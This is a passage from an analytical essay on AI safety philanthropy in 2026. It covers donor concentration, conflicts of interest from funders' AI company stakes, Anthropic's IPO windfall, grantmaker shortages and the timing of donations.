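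Manifund calculates a return on this early grant as if Timaeus had been a startup. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with a fifth of Resolution's $160 million grant, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023. The result is a 53-fold return, so the regrantors' $143,000 "became" $7.6 million, more than Manifund's entire regranting budget to date.

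The calculation gives the 2023 donors credit for everything that followed. Coefficient gave Timaeus another $3.5 million in 2025, and counting that money as well cuts the return from 53 to about 8. More importantly, the $32 million is money that Coefficient chose to give, not a result of the research. The regrantors did something useful in spotting a group that the largest funder later wanted to support, but that is an odd test for a programme meant to find what that funder misses.

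### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, drew a much darker conclusion from the small number of donors. He claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion turning the public against AI, according to Roytburg (2025) in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research as evidence of the spending, and a poll as evidence of its effect. In the poll, 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

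Weiss-Blatt's research is good evidence about who paid. She traced much of the funding of hundreds of groups to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest, and called the movement top-down rather than grassroots. The funders' own figures support her finding that a few donors gave much of the money, although her total includes research and other work that wasn't meant to persuade the public.

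The poll is poor evidence that the donors changed anyone's mind. Americans and Chinese people differ in their news, politics and recent experience of economic growth, and any of these could explain the 44-point gap. To support Sacks's claim, a poll would have to show that Americans became more hostile after hearing the donors' message, or that they feared what the donors warned about.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which aren't the billionaires' main concerns. The Zurich experiments found something similar, and American local votes in November 2026 seem to fit the pattern. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* reports that voters backed new restrictions on data centres or rejected new developments in 44 of the 45 local votes with complete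 counts, after campaigns mainly about noise, electricity bills and the environment. The center, one of the groups Sacks complains about, had a strong incentive to attribute the result to fears of catastrophe instead.

Open Philanthropy replied that technology had greatly improved human lives, that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concern about AI, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks. This answers the charge of hostility to technology, but not Weiss-Blatt's complaint that a few rich people have an outsized influence on the debate. That complaint would still be true even if they were all right about the danger.

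Funders' defenders also point to the industry's political money. The super PAC Leading the Future started with more than $100 million, and AI companies also employ their own lobbyists. Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure covers about a decade of giving, or about $100 million a year on average, and much of it paid for scientists instead of campaigns. Sacks also has an interest in the matter, as a venture capitalist who wants little regulation of AI. It is hard to see why the safety donors' spending makes public opinion "manufactured" if the industry's does not, though none of this shows that the donors' influence is harmless.

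### Donors who own part of the industry

More awkwardly for the funders, some of their money comes from the companies they worry about. Moskovitz and Tuna own no part of OpenAI, but Forbes India reported that their stake in Anthropic was worth about $500 million in November 2025. They had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year. Tuna said they did this to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

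Because of the transfer, a rise in Anthropic's value no longer makes the couple personally richer. It still gives them more to donate, so a grantmaker at Coefficient could see a reason to avoid harming the company. Without that stake, critics would have to base their case on the friendships and family ties between Anthropic and its early supporters, which a transfer of shares can't change.

In October 2026 Coefficient announced a stricter rule for new investments. By default, it and Good Ventures will keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets. The foundation says Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The charity will profit if the companies do well, but it has no say over AI policy and makes no grants to researchers.

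The OpenAI Foundation can't separate itself from its source of wealth so easily, because its main asset is its large stake in OpenAI. An honest study of OpenAI's models could reduce the value of that stake. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which would make it the second-largest funder. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the $130 million in AI grants it was finalising in June, so outsiders couldn't check whether any of the money had gone to critics of the company.

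### Company money for outside research

OpenAI said its $7.5 million gift to the UK's Alignment Project would pay for more of the proposals that the AI Security Institute had already vetted, and would not create a new selection process or influence the existing one. At the average project size, the gift was enough to fund about 12 of the 60 projects.

Those terms protect the selection of proposals, where a company could most easily favour its friends, but they do less to prevent influence before and after selection. Researchers who know OpenAI is a backer may avoid proposing work that would embarrass it, and the organisers may want to keep the company happy if they hope for a second gift. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropies also back the fund, which reduces this risk because no one company can close it by leaving.

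Other corporate gifts have narrower terms. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026, partly as those experts' time. Startups can apply only if they don't sell AI training data, which excludes Mercor's competitors. In October the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. That could be very useful to people who study large models, and it will also accustom them to Nvidia's products.

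Funding from AI companies can also be short-lived. The industry's joint AI Safety Fund, which began in 2023 with just over $10 million, has announced no new grantees in 2026 and seems to be winding down.

Stan argued in September 2026 that the problem had become general, and that independent scrutiny of advanced AI was "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Groups like Redwood have more money to investigate AI companies when AI shares rise, and less when they fall. Their funding does depend on the companies' success, but that doesn't mean they will go easy on them. Redwood's report on the Hugging Face breach was unflattering to OpenAI, and one report from a small nonprofit is unlikely to affect the share price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

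The greater danger may be that everyone's budget falls at the same time if AI share prices drop. Astralis takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees, which gives it some protection from pressure, but even its donors may hold AI shares, like almost anyone with a pension.

### Anthropic's flotation

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% higher that day.

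Anthropic's flotation raised the value of its founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares from $37.8 billion in the spring to $112 billion at the offer price, as ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reported. Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) cites an estimate that the fund, staff pledges and company matching could provide $156 billion. That estimate can't include the founders' whole pledge, since the pledge and the fund alone add up to about $187 billion.

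Very little of this is cash. The seven founders each made about $280 million, or about $2 billion in total, by selling shares in the flotation (Bond, 2026, *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading*). They have not said how much of it they will donate. Each kept a stake worth about $23 billion. Many of the company's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

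AI safety will also have to compete for the money. Nonprofits working on global health and animal welfare are courting the same employees, and the philosopher Peter Singer called the windfall a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. At least one founder plans to give to a US government savings programme for children. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told ABC News that few technology executives had managed to give away most of their fortunes.

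Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would match the total that the thirteen funders expect to give in 2026.

The flotation will also let AI company employees make more of the grant decisions. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with more shares, so a donor fund that keeps them gains and loses with the company. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have been AI company employees who had good judgement but no cash to give, and it now wants them to fund part of their regranting budgets themselves. If Anthropic's staff choose and pay for much of the research on Anthropic's models, it will be hard to persuade outsiders that the field is independent, even though these employees know the research well and some would no doubt fund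 their employer's critics.

### From scarce money to scarce grantmakers

Absorptive capacity is how much money a field can take in before extra money stops producing useful work. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, people usually complained that there was too little money. Groups lost grants they had counted on, and Open Philanthropy's technical grants, apart from those for testing, fell sharply over the next two years.

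Even then, the shortage was partly one of staff. Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, wrote in a forum comment that its giving had depended too much on how many technical grantmakers it could hire. While applicants complained that nobody would fund them, his team went looking for excellent projects and was surprised by how few were ready for funding.

Both complaints are still partly true. In 2026 a new initiative called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give away and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but it funded only 33 projects, at an average of about $30,000 each. At least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Funding them at the same average would have cost less than $1.8 million, about 0.1% of what the large funders expect to give this year.

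Small projects like these need little money, but a grantmaker may spend as long on a $30,000 proposal as on a $3 million one. Coefficient has mostly handed them to other organizations, such as BlueDot, which has made more than 1,200 small grants. Coefficient also closed one of its calls for proposals so that its staff could look for people to fill particular gaps. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that this headhunting takes far more staff time per dollar, but that the best applications weren't arriving on their own.

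Luke Muehlhauser, who helps run Coefficient's AI grantmaking, says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year. He said this while recruiting, though other large funders have told 80,000 Hours the same thing. Coefficient wrote in September 2026 that staff time was the main limit on its work and that it was hiring aggressively. By mid-October its careers page listed no open roles. It may have filled them, but a funder that short of staff would normally keep advertising.

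Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 with 43 people on its AI teams, or about $8 million per person. It managed this partly by making bigger grants. Most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made for catastrophic risks date from this year. A funder can therefore get around a shortage of grantmakers by making larger grants, but these commitments are too recent to show whether the recipients can use the money.

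The $160 million for Resolution will be a harder test. If each researcher costs $400,000 a year, including computing, the grant would pay for 80 people for five years. People who can do difficult alignment research are scarce, and *When you donate can matter more than where* suggests that roughly half of the founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute. So far the grant has moved experienced researchers between employers, and the British government has lost some of the people who understood the subject best. The researchers may well achieve more together.

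Coefficient reportedly promised $108 million of the grant outright and made the other $52 million conditional. It could then withhold about a third of the money if the organisation can't grow as planned. This is a sensible way to fund a new group quickly, provided the conditions concern the quality of its research. The group could easily meet a hiring target by lowering its standards.

Coefficient opened Project Tailwind in September 2026 to create more AI safety organisations to fund. The programme invites people to start ambitious ones and lists those Coefficient would like to see. Funding ranges from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand. Coefficient especially wants founders from the leading AI companies, where it thinks many employees could do more good by starting their own organisations.

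Tailwind could greatly increase the field's capacity if there are good founders who only lacked an invitation. But if those founders are already running safety teams, it will have the same drawback as Resolution. A safety researcher who leaves Anthropic to start a nonprofit gives the field another organisation but no additional researcher, and may lose access to the models that made the work possible.

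Some funders are trying methods that need less of a grantmaker's time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting AI companies to inspect each other's security under independent supervision. A prize is awarded for a result, so nobody has to judge in advance who will achieve it. This works for inspections because people can tell whether one has happened, but it would work badly for alignment research, where people disagree about what success looks like.

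Scott Alexander, who runs the grant programme at Astral Codex Ten, hopes to automate some of the work of judging grant applications. In *Open Thread 456* he asked people who know the field to rate the value of about 80 AI safety accomplishments, then to predict his ratings, so that he could separate real disagreement from careless answers. A model built from the survey answers could sort hundreds of small applications quickly. It would also reproduce the views of the people who took the survey, most of whom probably belong to the same circles as today's grantmakers.

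### Spending now or waiting

The case for spending quickly depends on when very capable AI arrives. If it is a few years away, a grant made in 2029 may come too late to matter. Coefficient also expects other donors to start giving, and wants organisations to be big enough by then to use the new money well.

The expected wave of money is itself a reason to spend early. 80,000 Hours thinks AI safety could eventually receive almost $5 billion a year. Suppose it gets there in 2028, and that each doubling of the field's budget brings the same extra benefit, as in the earlier discussion of diminishing returns. A dollar would then do 2.7 times as much good in 2026 as in 2028:

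$5 billion ÷ $1.85 billion ≈ 2.7

A donor who waited would have to earn about 64% a year on the money to break even. Almost no investment does that. Anthropic's shares are an exception, since the founders' pledge tripled in value within the year, and someone who had sold early in 2026 to make grants would have given up a large gain. But nobody can count on a repeat. The 64% figure also holds only if there are enough good projects to fund today.

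That assumption is where the case for waiting is strongest. Money spent on mediocre work now won't be available for good work later, and a field that grows too fast may fill up with people who do mediocre work and train others to do the same. Waiting also lets donors learn which research helped. If AI systems become good at doing alignment research themselves, a large reserve could buy a lot of it when it matters most, although that moment could be short and other buyers would want the same chips.

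Chen raised a further risk by asking how exposed safety funders would be if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation, have much of their wealth tied up in AI. The question was one of several he wrote for a meeting of AI safety strategists in October 2026 and published, with comments from about five people, a week after Anthropic went public.

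One answer he received was a 10% chance of such a crash, which implies an expected loss on AI shares of only 8%. A donor who cared only about the average could ignore that loss, but the grantees can't, because in a crash they would all lose most of their support at once, as some did when FTX failed.

One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. On this view, AI shares are a good holding for a safety donor because they are worth most when AI is advancing quickly and the money is most needed. A donor who accepts this has less reason to sell quickly.

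The argument assumes that the shares would fall because AI had become less dangerous. Chen gave an example of another cause, which is that the government could shut Anthropic down in favour of a rival's chatbot. AI would then be as capable as before, but much of the money for making it safe would be gone. A slowdown would also give researchers more years to work on alignment, and somebody would have to pay for them.

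A donor could protect researchers from a crash without delaying their work by selling some AI shares now and setting aside enough cash to honour existing multi-year grants. Anthropic's employees can't sell until their shares unlock in the spring, which is a good reason for charities not to hire yet on the basis of those employees' pledges.
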